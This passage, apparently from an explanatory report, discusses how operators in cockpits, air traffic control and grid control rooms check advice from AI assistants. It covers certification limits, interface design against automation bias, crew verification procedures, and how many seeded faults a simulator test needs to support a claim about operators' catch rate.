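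The operator's check would not close the gap. According to 120magl, "extremely improbable", the rarest category in the proposed rules, means less than once in a billion hours. In the invented control room, operators follow 30 wrong recommendations in 8,760 hours, or about one every 12 days. Even if only one in 10,000 of these led to a catastrophe, a cockpit assistant with the same record would exceed the limit by a factor of more than 300.

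Machine learning also limits the kind of evidence available. For conventional aviation software, developers usually show that they followed a rigorous process and trace each requirement to the code that implements it, rather than assigning a failure probability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this approach breaks down for neural networks because their behaviour comes from training and numerical weights, which no requirements document specifies. EASA therefore asks for measured performance, with a margin for the likely drop between test data and real use. It also cautions that these figures are averages, so a good result can hide a region of the domain where the tool is often wrong.

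*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites research suggesting that machine learning can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C for some applications, including software that classifies runway signs. It also cites a review that found no single method sufficient at all levels of criticality.

EASA's newer proposals may change the limits, but applicants have little reason yet to plan on levels A or B. The agency told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 would initially limit the criticality of AI systems. 120magl reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels AL2 to AL6, with automated taxiing as an example of AL3. The 2024 guidance excluded AL3, so the proposal could relax the limits, but only if the two documents use the same scale.

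Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper appears to loosen one restriction. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft would allow a reduction of one assurance level for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor. The draft would also admit off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality. Neither change would open levels A and B to machine learning, so an applicant should assume that the 2024 exclusions still apply unless the final text removes them.

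That text may take some time. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The joint industry standard for AI in aviation is also unfinished. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

### A precedent from nuclear control rooms

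Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar question about conventional software. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which operators misread the state of the reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install a safety parameter display system. This screen shows the most important measurements together so that operators can quickly judge whether the plant is safe. The Commission set out the requirements in 1982 in Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737.

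The display did not have to meet the standards for safety-grade equipment, or keep working after any single failure. The Commission reasoned that the display supplemented the control-room instruments, which already had to give operators the information they needed and remained subject to the full requirements. In return, the plant had to isolate the display electrically from the safety systems, write procedures for assessing the plant's condition with and without the display, and train operators to handle accidents both ways.

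A grid company or airline could build its case for a passive assistant in the same way, by proving that the tool is isolated, keeping the original instruments and practising without the tool. But isolation does not make the evidence independent, because a display can receive its signal from a safety sensor through an isolating device, which protects the sensor from faults in the display but passes on any error in the measurement.

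The precedent also covers a narrower task than many AI assistants perform. The safety parameter display shows measurements and leaves the operator to decide what to do, so it is closest to EASA's Level 1A. An assistant that recommends an action could satisfy the same isolation rule and still lead an operator to stop looking at the instruments the Commission's argument relies on.

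## Designing advice that an operator can check in time

Designers can build an AI assistant that only shows measurements, as the nuclear safety display does, or one that recommends an action. They must also decide how many options it gives, when it gives them and what evidence comes with them. Each choice affects whether the operator has time to check the advice.

### Showing the state or recommending an action

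An operator who is given a display of the situation has to work out a remedy. This takes effort, but the operator starts from the evidence, which Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, call forward reasoning. An operator who starts from a recommendation tends to reason backward, from the answer to the data, which is more prone to error.

In one study, 32 professional pilots made diversion decisions with four versions of a cockpit tool. One recommended up to three airports once the pilot had selected the type of emergency. Another marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight but made no recommendations. A third gave these hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency, and the fourth had no AI. With the continuous hints, pilots thought more about matters outside the system's limits. They decided faster when they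 had both hints and recommendations, probably because they already knew the surrounding airports when the emergency began. The researchers caution that this support for forward reasoning can break down.

Recommendations did better in a medical experiment. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 medical professionals limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants were right more often with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary alone brought no significant improvement. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of support, so the recommendation may not have caused the improvement. Neither kind of support slowed decisions.

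Giving people information first and a recommendation later worked best in both studies. That is a reasonable default when the operator has minutes to spare.

Good design can also make a status display quicker to read. In Zhang, Liu and Hußmann's *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), one of the four pilots interviewed explained that he looks at whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green range rather than interpreting a reading of 270 bar. A tool can also direct attention without giving a verdict. Zhang, Feger and colleagues describe software that marks regions of a tissue image for a pathologist to examine. Its designers set it to mark generously, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in those regions can be fairly confident that there is none in the rest of the image, but also spends more time on false leads.

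If a status display is poor, operators read its values one by one or stop looking at it. If they can name the recommended action but not the fault it addresses, they have let the recommendation replace too much of their own thinking.

### One option or several

Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024), showed six airline pilots mock-ups of COMBI, a rerouting assistant from the European research project HAIKU. When COMBI offered one route, the pilots decided quickly, and the researchers suspected that they might accept it even if it was not the best. With two or three routes, they took longer and compared them, and they preferred the version with three. The study can only suggest a tendency, because it had six participants and the versions differed in other ways. Every version could also load the chosen route into the flight management system on request,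 so COMBI is not advisory-only, but the finding about how many routes to display still applies.

Giving an operator more options does not guarantee an independent check on the AI's advice. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians reasoned most deeply when they had several plausible plans in mind and used an AI to distinguish between them. One clinician chose by comparing the outcomes the AI predicted, so an error in the predictions would have affected the comparison. Likewise, if an AI suggests three diversion airports using old weather data, all three may be wrong for the same reason.

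If a pilot needs 40 seconds to check one suggested airport, checking three takes two minutes. When time is short, the system could show one recommendation, the main alternative, and why the alternative ranked lower. If operators accept a single option within seconds and cannot name another, the system is probably showing too few options. If they always take the top entry of a long list, the other entries only give them more to read.

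### Unprompted advice or advice on request

Pilots told Zhang, Liu and Hußmann that they worried about alerts that no longer fit the situation. The crew has to dismiss these alerts, often when it is already busy. Giving advice only on request avoids this, but the operator then has to realise there is something to ask and find time to ask it.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a person who works on every case alone and consults the AI only when unsure. Decisions improved, but the workload rose because the person attempted every case by hand first. The simulation did not test whether the improvement justified the extra work. This way of working also does not catch mistakes an operator is confident about, because the operator would not consult the AI on them.

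HAIKU provides some evidence of what users want. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes 165 requirements that Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, drew up for the project and applied to COMBI and two other prototypes. One of the others, FOCUS, helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock, such as a lightning strike, by highlighting the instrument that needs attention. Pilots wanted a voice to back up the highlighting, and the developers added one. They also found red too strong a colour. In the emergency, the pilots did not use the supporting displays on the cockpit tablet. Unprompted advice for a startled pilot therefore has to be brief and appear where the pilot is already looking.

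The third prototype, ISA, suggests the order of landings and take-offs to a tower controller. It applies a change if the controller does nothing, so it is not advisory-only. Controllers expected to use it mainly when they were busy, which is when they would have the least time to check its suggestions.

A designer could reserve unprompted advice for urgent matters that the operator may not have noticed, and put the rest on a quiet display. If operators acknowledge alerts without reading them, there are too many. If they consult the tool only after acting, asking takes too long or they don't know when to ask.

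### Recommending first or criticising the operator's plan

An assistant could look for faults in a plan the operator has already chosen instead of recommending an action, much as CASSY proposed corrections to pilots in the 1990s. The operator then forms an independent view first, and a criticism is often easier to check than a recommendation. A pilot can confirm that a runway is closed by reading one notice, but confirming that an airport is the best choice means comparing it with others.

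Studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review found that asking people for a provisional decision before showing them AI advice can make them less likely to accept the advice, whether or not it is correct. Users also found such systems less useful.

Time pressure complicates the choice between showing the AI's advice first and having the AI critique the operator's decision. In one of the reviewed experiments, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time stayed closer to wrong predictions. In another, they decided first, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. In a third, advice given first led to faster answers with similar accuracy under time pressure. None of the participants were experts in the task, but the results suggest that people in a hurry stick with whichever answer came first. If so, critiquing is safer only if the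 operator's first answer is usually good.

A critique must also arrive at the right moment. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared AI recommendations with AI feedback on people's own written reasoning about investments. Early suggestions risked anchoring people to the AI's view, while participants who had already thought through their decision gained little from feedback. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes academic reviewers who ignored AI comments because they found them too general. One reviewer resented criticism of a draft he considered finished.

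The assistant should give its advice after the operator has a provisional plan and before anyone carries it out. Typing out the plan would take up a pilot's valuable time, but the assistant could read the destination from the route already entered, over a link that only receives data. It should also list what it has examined. Otherwise a pilot may take the absence of criticism as approval of the whole plan, including the weather, when the assistant checked only fuel and runway length. If operators start submitting careless plans for the assistant to correct, they are no longer making an independent first judgement.

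### Reasons, confidence and evidence

Explanations can make operators accept more advice without helping them recognise when it is wrong. Wrong advice can also come with a convincing reason, so operators reassured by such reasons will accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. If operators in the invented control room behaved the same way, explanations would cut their false rejections from about 2,980 a year to 2,515, and the operators would catch 38 errors instead of 40. The share of right decisions would rise from about 70% to 74%, so the tool would look better and be more useful, but the operator's check would protect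 the grid no better than before.

The effect of an explanation may depend on the user's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people whose own first choice was wrong when the AI was right. Among those with no experience of AI, 76.7% switched to the AI's answer when it came with a text explanation, compared with 51.1% of experienced users. Overall, participants trusted the AI in about a third of the cases where it was wrong.

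Other studies are more favourable to explanations. Zhang, Feger and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice under certain conditions, though they question how often those conditions hold in practice. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, explanations may help more when a task is difficult or the reward is high, because reading them is then worth the effort. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study of language models in which explanations increased reliance, while links to sources helped users reject incorrect answers.

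An explanation is most useful for catching errors when it states a premise the operator can test. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic while a display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One agent treated an aircraft catching up with another as a risk. A controller noted that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "basically nothing", and the controllers judged the agent overcautious. The display had given them a specific assumption to compare with their own knowledge. However, these agents acted rather than advised, and the sessions did not measure how often controllers would find such errors.

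*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from those that help them understand how reliable the system is. A confidence figure is the second kind. Zhang, Feger and colleagues report that such figures have repeatedly helped people rely on AI more appropriately, but only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of all recommendations marked 90% should be correct. Models can also give wrong recommendations with high confidence.

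Even an informative confidence display can lower the share of errors that operators catch. Suppose the assistant in the invented control room marks 500 of its 10,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these include 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Operators examine the marked recommendations closely and catch 54 of the 60 errors. If they check the rest less carefully and catch only 12 of the other 40, the total is 66, compared with 70 before. The display raises the total only if they catch more than 16 of those 40.

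Raw evidence takes the longest to use. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that replays an agent's decisions step by step, and argues that this much detail suits later review but would burden controllers in routine work. HAIKU's tower controllers found one line of explanation enough for ISA. Pilots using FOCUS had little time for any explanation, while COMBI's users could open a further layer of reasons. Kirwan's requirements also cover whether users can see the data the AI ignored, get uncertainty estimates on request and check the system's true status on displays that the AI does not filter.

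A sensible layout would show one testable reason beside the advice, keep the supporting data one tap away, and place an independent instrument elsewhere. If operators never open the data, or justify accepting advice by repeating the assistant's explanation, the layout is not helping them check the advice.

### A time budget for a cockpit failure

Suppose an airliner loses part of its hydraulic system on approach and the assistant recommends continuing the landing. The time left over is the time available minus the time the crew needs to recover from the surprise, read the advice, consult an independent source, confer and act. Kirwan says a startle response usually lasts about 20 seconds. The other durations are invented, and the table assumes the steps happen one after another.

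| Seconds | Failure with 3 minutes left | With 2 minutes left | With 1 minute left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Recover from the surprise | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Read the advice | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Consult an independent source | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Confer with the other pilot | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Act | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Time left over | 70 | 10 | −50 |

The full sequence takes 110 seconds. With one minute left, the crew can recover, read the advice and act on it in 50 seconds, but cannot check it. With two minutes left, the crew has just enough time to check it too, unless the assistant takes 15 seconds to answer. Response time is therefore a safety requirement for the tool, and the organisation should measure it on the slowest realistic query.

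A warning may leave operators enough time to act on advice but too little to check it. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes a system that advises surrounding aircraft how to keep clear of one making an emergency landing. The system gave 93.5% of its advisories at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict, so that crews could interpret, accept and carry out the manoeuvre. By the timings in the table, even a crew that was not startled would need 30 seconds to read and act, so a 35-second warning would leave five seconds to consult another source and confer.

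Designers can sometimes make time for the check by warning earlier or by putting the independent reading on a permanent display. If 45 seconds of searching becomes a 10-second glance, the full sequence takes 75 seconds, which is still too long for a failure that leaves the crew one minute to act. For such cases, the airline could rely on a practised procedure and have the assistant withhold its recommendation. If the airline keeps the recommendation, the safety case should assume that the crew will follow it.

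An assistant can also give operators time to check its advice. Kirwan reports that a crew takes 12 to 15 minutes to find a new destination by hand, while COMBI takes less than one. A crew with only ten minutes could not complete the search alone. With three suggestions from COMBI, it could spend two minutes checking each airport and have about three minutes left to confer and act. Those checks would not show whether COMBI had missed a better airport.

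### Who asks, who verifies and what they say aloud

Airline crews already divide work between the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and the pilot monitoring, who watches the systems and assists. In interviews with Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, pilots described fixed phrases and checklists in which each step has an expected result. If the result is different, the crew knows the checklist may not fit the problem.

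An airline could extend this practice to an assistant. The pilot monitoring would make the query so that the pilot flying could concentrate on flying. Before hearing the answer, the pilot flying would say what they expected it to be. This takes a few seconds and gives the crew some of the benefit of committing to a judgment before seeing the advice. If the answer was not what the pilot expected, the crew would also know to ask for reasons, which one interviewee wanted when a system's suggestion differed from his own view.

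The pilot monitoring would read out the recommendation and the age of its data, then open an independent source and state the value found there. The pilot would give the figures, such as "Landing distance 1,900 metres, runway 2,400", so that the other pilot could compare them, and because a busy pilot can say "checked" without looking. The captain would accept or reject the advice in words that could not be mistaken for an acknowledgement of hearing it. If there was no time to consult the source, the pilot monitoring would say "unchecked", so that the captain knew the advice had not been verified.

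The airline would have to time this procedure in a simulator, since every phrase takes up some of the time available. It should also watch for crews in which one pilot queries the assistant, reads the advice and accepts it alone while the other merely agrees. A pilot flying alone would not need time to confer, but would have to fly while reading the advice and consulting the source.

### Every acceptance as an act of oversight

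In air traffic control, controllers check advice as part of their ordinary work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight with at least three layers: people who monitor and correct individual outputs in real time, people who monitor and improve the system as a whole, and people who enforce the rules. In its air traffic control example, the controller oversees the AI while using it, by deciding whether to accept or override each suggestion.

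The controller looks for errors by watching the AI's alerts and predictions, noticing unusual information, and checking both against other sources, such as flight strips, which record each flight's details. The framework then gives the controller six options: accept the suggestion, override it, modify it, ask someone else to verify it, temporarily disable the function, or report the problem to technical staff. An interface with only "accept" and "reject" supports two of these. To modify a suggestion safely, the controller may need the tool to recalculate the result, and asking a pilot to verify something takes radio time.

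Gaube and colleagues find that this oversight can fail when workload is heavy or when the division of responsibility between controller and supervisor is unclear. If an assistant makes 60 suggestions in a busy hour and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, the controller needs 20 minutes for checking. A controller with only ten minutes available can check half the suggestions properly or all of them superficially, but the log will contain 60 decisions either way.

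An assistant that adds a suggestion every minute changes an air traffic controller's workload. The framework's example, which describes infeasible oversight as almost unheard of in air traffic control, may therefore be true only of present systems. An organisation introducing such an assistant should set a maximum rate of suggestions for each controller, based on measured checking times. The controller would remain responsible for judging each suggestion. The supervisor would be responsible for watching the total load and switching the assistant off when suggestions arrive faster than the controller can check them.

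## Testing what operators do when the advice is wrong

A log of 60 accepted suggestions doesn't show how many wrong ones the controller would have refused. To find out, testers have to give operators wrong advice on purpose and record what they do. This would be reckless on a live grid or a passenger flight, so they use a simulator and prepare the wrong advice, known as seeded faults, in advance. Because they know which advice is wrong, they can calculate how much of it operators catch.

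### Counting three kinds of error

Much of the method comes from 1990s research on automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in computerised "glass" cockpits and distinguished two forms of the bias: commission errors (following a wrong instruction) and omission errors (missing a problem that the automation did not announce).

A test of an advisory-only assistant should also count how often operators reject correct advice. Otherwise an operator who rejected everything would have a perfect record of catching wrong advice, even though the assistant would be useless.

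*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simple simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a false instruction for the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

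| Events | Average errors with the aid | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 with a false instruction | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| All 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The aid cut total errors by almost a third, but students who used it followed 65% of the false instructions and missed 41% of the unannounced events. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, so the events were easy to notice. A tester who looked only at total errors would not have seen this problem. Testers need to run the same scenarios with and without the tool to separate the errors it causes from those operators would have made anyway.

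The students made errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid took over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation can't show which came first.

### Making the test realistic

Skitka's participants were students, and following a false instruction had no serious consequences for them. But professional experience may not help much. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the crew alerting system gave a false engine fire message, virtually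 all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Asking operators what they would do with a doubtful recommendation, or how much they trust the tool, is therefore no substitute for watching them.

The false alarm trial had no comparison group, so some of these pilots might have shut down the engine even without the automated message. Aviation Today also cites a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the condition for them. If shutting it down was a mistake, as the article implies, a third of the aided crews' errors would have happened without the equipment.

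A seeded fault also has to come as a surprise. If testers announce that some of the advice in the next hour will be wrong, operators will check it much more carefully than they do at work. Testers can tell operators that the tool is fallible, as Skitka did, without revealing when it will fail, and explain the faults afterwards. They also need to stop participants from warning their colleagues, which is difficult in a control room with only eight operators.

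The test workload should match that of the real job. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) warns that pilots may rely on automation more when they are short of time. A catch rate measured on a quiet simulated shift may therefore overstate how often operators catch wrong advice on a busy one, with its radio calls, competing alarms and deadlines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita) looks for the causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation, so an organisation should test its own operators on the screens they will use, with their normal staffing and procedures.

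Testers should also record where operators look. If an operator never looks at the gauge that contradicts the advice, the organisation may need to move the gauge or allow more time. If the operator looks at it and follows the advice anyway, moving the gauge won't help.

### Reminders, a second person and training

Some of the obvious remedies for automation bias did not work when Skitka's team tested them. In a second experiment, 144 students performed the same kind of task, either alone or in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Some participants learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

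On average, participants followed 3.25 of six false instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Adding a second person or the word "Verify" made no significant difference. Participants who knew about automation bias followed 2.59 false instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could verify. The training had no effect on missed events, and even the group that knew about automation bias followed 43% of the false instructions.

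The experiment could easily have missed a reduction of half an error per crew, because it compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and the results varied widely. It therefore doesn't prove that a second person is useless. The co-pilots also had no specific duty to consult another source and read out a value, which the crew procedure described earlier requires. But an airline shouldn't count on such a procedure to catch errors until it has tested crews with seeded faults.

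### How suggestions change what people examine

Operators sometimes consider poor advice before following it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four cases with bad weather ahead. Ten pilots drew their own routes, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met their limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and automatically received a suggestion as soon as the computer detected a problem.

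In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. The suggested route passed between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce a difference of three or more pilots between the first and last groups about 30% of the time.

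The pilots' spoken reasoning is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion also worked out a different kind of route in detail. Several drew a western route but rejected it because it had moderate turbulence towards the end. They then accepted the computer's eastern route by default, without considering that the forecast around it might be wrong.

In another case, the computer's route turned south close to the edge of a storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 chose it, compared with two of the ten who drew their own. Six of those ten stayed farther from the storm. Drawing a route one leg at a time made pilots zoom in on the turn, where they saw how close the storm was. Most of the pilots who could get suggestions judged the finished route on a national map. All these routes were acceptable. The researchers had designed the tools but had not foreseen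 the effect in this case. They considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because it doesn't identify which feature of the tool changed the pilots' reasoning.

Some pilots also chose inefficient routes when they received no suggestions. In a third case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes flew into headwinds, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes than the better detour. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the reasonable western route.

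Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied advice on icing, where an error can make the aircraft stall. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where ice had formed, and the third had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The aid was correct 70% of the time.

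Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose project included this experiment, report that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures combine the command and status displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues conclude that commands may be preferable when pilots must respond immediately, even at the risk of a wrong action, and that a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

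Some of the 89% may not be automation bias, because the term applies only when the operator had other evidence they could have used. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right. A pilot in icing has much less evidence. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots by the same project, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots can't see the tail. Pilots in the simulator could also feel the airframe or controls shake. For each seeded fault, testers should record what evidence would have exposed it and when the operator could have noticed it. If there was none, a high miss rate suggests that an instrument is missing, and more vigilance won't help much.

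### Two cockpit assistants compared at MIT

In the 1990s experiments, fixed programs gave the automated advice. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) tested a large language model against LISA, an adviser built by the researchers, who were from MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs. Both assistants could only speak and write to the pilot. LISA compares the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and near-accidents and gives short warnings unprompted. The language model, Claude 3 Opus from 2024, answered questions by text or voice and could search the aircraft's manuals, airport information and instructional videos.

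The 23 volunteers knew they would test one of two systems, but not which one. Each flew alone, playing a commercial pilot taking off from the mountain airport of Telluride, Colorado, in a fully loaded Beech G36, a small propeller aircraft. The researchers set the temperature at 39 °C, because aircraft climb less well in hot, thin air. They also added a wind that favoured runway 9, which slopes upward towards a closed canyon, although taking off in the opposite direction was safer.

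In the first scenario, the engine lost some power. The pilot could tell only from the engine speed, which was 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The correct decision was not to take off, and 80% of the pilots with LISA made it. All 11 pilots with the language model took off, lost control and crashed.

In the second scenario, the engine worked normally and pilots had up to two attempts to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. Every pilot with LISA succeeded, compared with four of the 11 with the language model.

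By then, nine of those 11 pilots had stopped using the language model. The other two got a wrong answer about the flaps, the movable surfaces that add lift at low speed. The manual called for the flaps to be up in these conditions, but most training aircraft take off better with them slightly extended. The model gave the answer for a training aircraft, although the correct manual was among the documents it could search. Its error confirmed what most pilots already assumed, and both pilots crashed.

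Arnold and colleagues say in their abstract that the language model led directly to these two crashes, but in their results section they say more cautiously that its answers contributed to them. The cautious claim is better supported, because five of the nine pilots who did not use the model also crashed. Two cases are too few to show that the model raised the crash rate, but they do show how it can do harm. A pilot who doubted the flap setting could ask the model and be wrongly reassured.

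The study had no unaided group. In the second scenario, the nine pilots who stopped using the model were close to an unaided group, but they had just crashed in the first scenario and lost confidence in their assistant. The two assistants also differed in when they gave advice and where it came from, so the experiment can't show whether LISA did better because it gave advice first or because it relied on accident reports.

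Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply:

- The team ran it in Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020, a consumer product, and gave pilots ten minutes to practise, in a different aircraft.
- Private pilots made up a larger share of the volunteers than of US pilots, and airline pilots a smaller one.
- Everyone flew the scenarios in the same order and learned after the first that the engine had failed.
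- The percentages leave out any pilot who declined to fly, although declining was a safe choice.
- The team modelled both scenarios on real accidents, the kind of event LISA draws on, so LISA may have been unusually well prepared.

At most 12 pilots used LISA, so even their perfect result in the second scenario is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, but the gap between the groups in the first scenario is far too large to be due to chance. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes about flaps, but the study doesn't give an error rate for any model.

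The researchers did not seed wrong warnings into LISA's advice, so the results show how well pilots can do with good advice, but not whether they would have caught bad advice. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA and then blamed it for not preventing the accidents, so tests should also count how often operators reject correct advice. The pilots' ratings were less reliable than their flight results, because some pilots gave the language model a middling score when they had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers.

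### Control rooms and the current trials

Most of this evidence comes from cockpits, but *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an experiment identical to the flight-planning one with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan flights from the ground, so their work is closer to that of a control room. The experiment was designed to find out when computer-generated plans improve or harm dispatchers' planning and how those plans change their reasoning.

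A grid company could adapt this design. Each operator would work several simulated afternoons, half with the assistant and half without. The order would vary between operators so that practice didn't favour either condition. On one afternoon with the assistant, it would recommend a switching action that relieved line A but overloaded line B, an error the operator could find by running the separate load-flow program. On another, it would fail to mention an overload that the ordinary forecast showed. On the other afternoons with the assistant, its advice would be correct, and the testers would count how often operators rejected it.

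An operator who does not carry out wrong advice may have been interrupted by another alarm without noticing the error. Testers should therefore ask operators why they acted as they did, after each session and before revealing the fault. They should also decide before testing what counts as following the advice, including how to score an operator who starts the switching action and stops halfway.

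Two recent cockpit trials compared pilots' work with and without an AI assistant. The Stanford and US Air Force trial had 24 pilots, and the AIR-DA trial had 21. According to FlightGlobal, the Stanford researchers also used a ground simulator for rare or cascading failures they considered too dangerous to attempt in flight, and planned to publish their results in an academic paper. In the AIR-DA trial, each pilot flew each of three situations twice, once with the assistant and once without. CORDIS reports that the team used eye tracking, recorded the pilots' strategic decisions and asked about their trust in the system, but it gives no results.

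Neither account mentions deliberately wrong advice. Without it, the trials can show whether the assistants reduce workload or improve decisions, but they can't reliably measure how often operators catch wrong advice, because the assistants would make errors only by chance.

### How many seeded faults a claim needs

Suppose operators catch every one of 30 seeded faults. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero. If they miss a share p of all such faults, the chance that they miss none out of n is:

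(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true miss rate is 9.5%, a test with 30 faults has a 5% chance of showing no misses. A test of this size with no misses therefore rules out miss rates above about 10% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of faults approximates this upper limit, giving 10% for 30 faults and 1% for 300.

Any misses raise the number of faults needed for the same claim.

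| Claim at 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators miss fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Operators miss fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Operators miss fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The experiments described above suggest that most organisations will find far more misses than this. If operators in the invented control room caught 21 of 30 seeded faults, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 70%, but anything from about 52% to 83% would be plausible. With 100 wrong recommendations a year, they might follow between 17 and 48 of them. If they caught 210 of 300 seeded faults, the plausible range for their catch rate would narrow to between 65% and 75%.

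These calculations assume that each fault is an independent trial, which is not true if the same few people face them all. In Skitka's first experiment, 23% of the students followed all six false instructions. If every student had the same 65% chance of following each one, only about 8% would have followed all six. The students therefore differed in how likely they were to follow false instructions, and her figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.24 between one person's responses to different ones.

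If each person faces m of the n faults and the correlation is r, the test is worth about as much as this number of independent faults:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With Skitka's correlation, testing ten operators on 30 faults each gives only as much information as about 38 independent faults. Even if the operators missed none, the test could rule out only miss rates above about 8%, not 1%. Testing 60 operators on five faults each would also take 300 faults, but would give as much information as about 153 independent ones and rule out miss rates above about 2%. Recruiting more operators therefore helps more than giving the same operators more faults.

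Recruiting a large number of pilots is rarely practical. An expert quoted by Inside Science called 16 pilots a reasonable number for one simulator study because realistic simulations are expensive and difficult to run. If 16 pilots each faced one surprise fault and all caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 17%.

Testers also have to choose between seeing enough faults and keeping the fault rate realistic. If one recommendation in 100 were wrong, as in the invented control room, 300 faults would require 30,000 recommendations, or three years of work. Researchers therefore make their tools wrong far more often. Skitka's aid failed in 12% of events, and the icing aid was wrong 30% of the time. Operators who see that many errors are likely to become more suspicious than they would be on the job. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid gave more false instructions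 made fewer errors of both kinds. The catch rate in such a test is therefore probably higher than it would be with an assistant that is rarely wrong, even before operators have spent months getting used to it.

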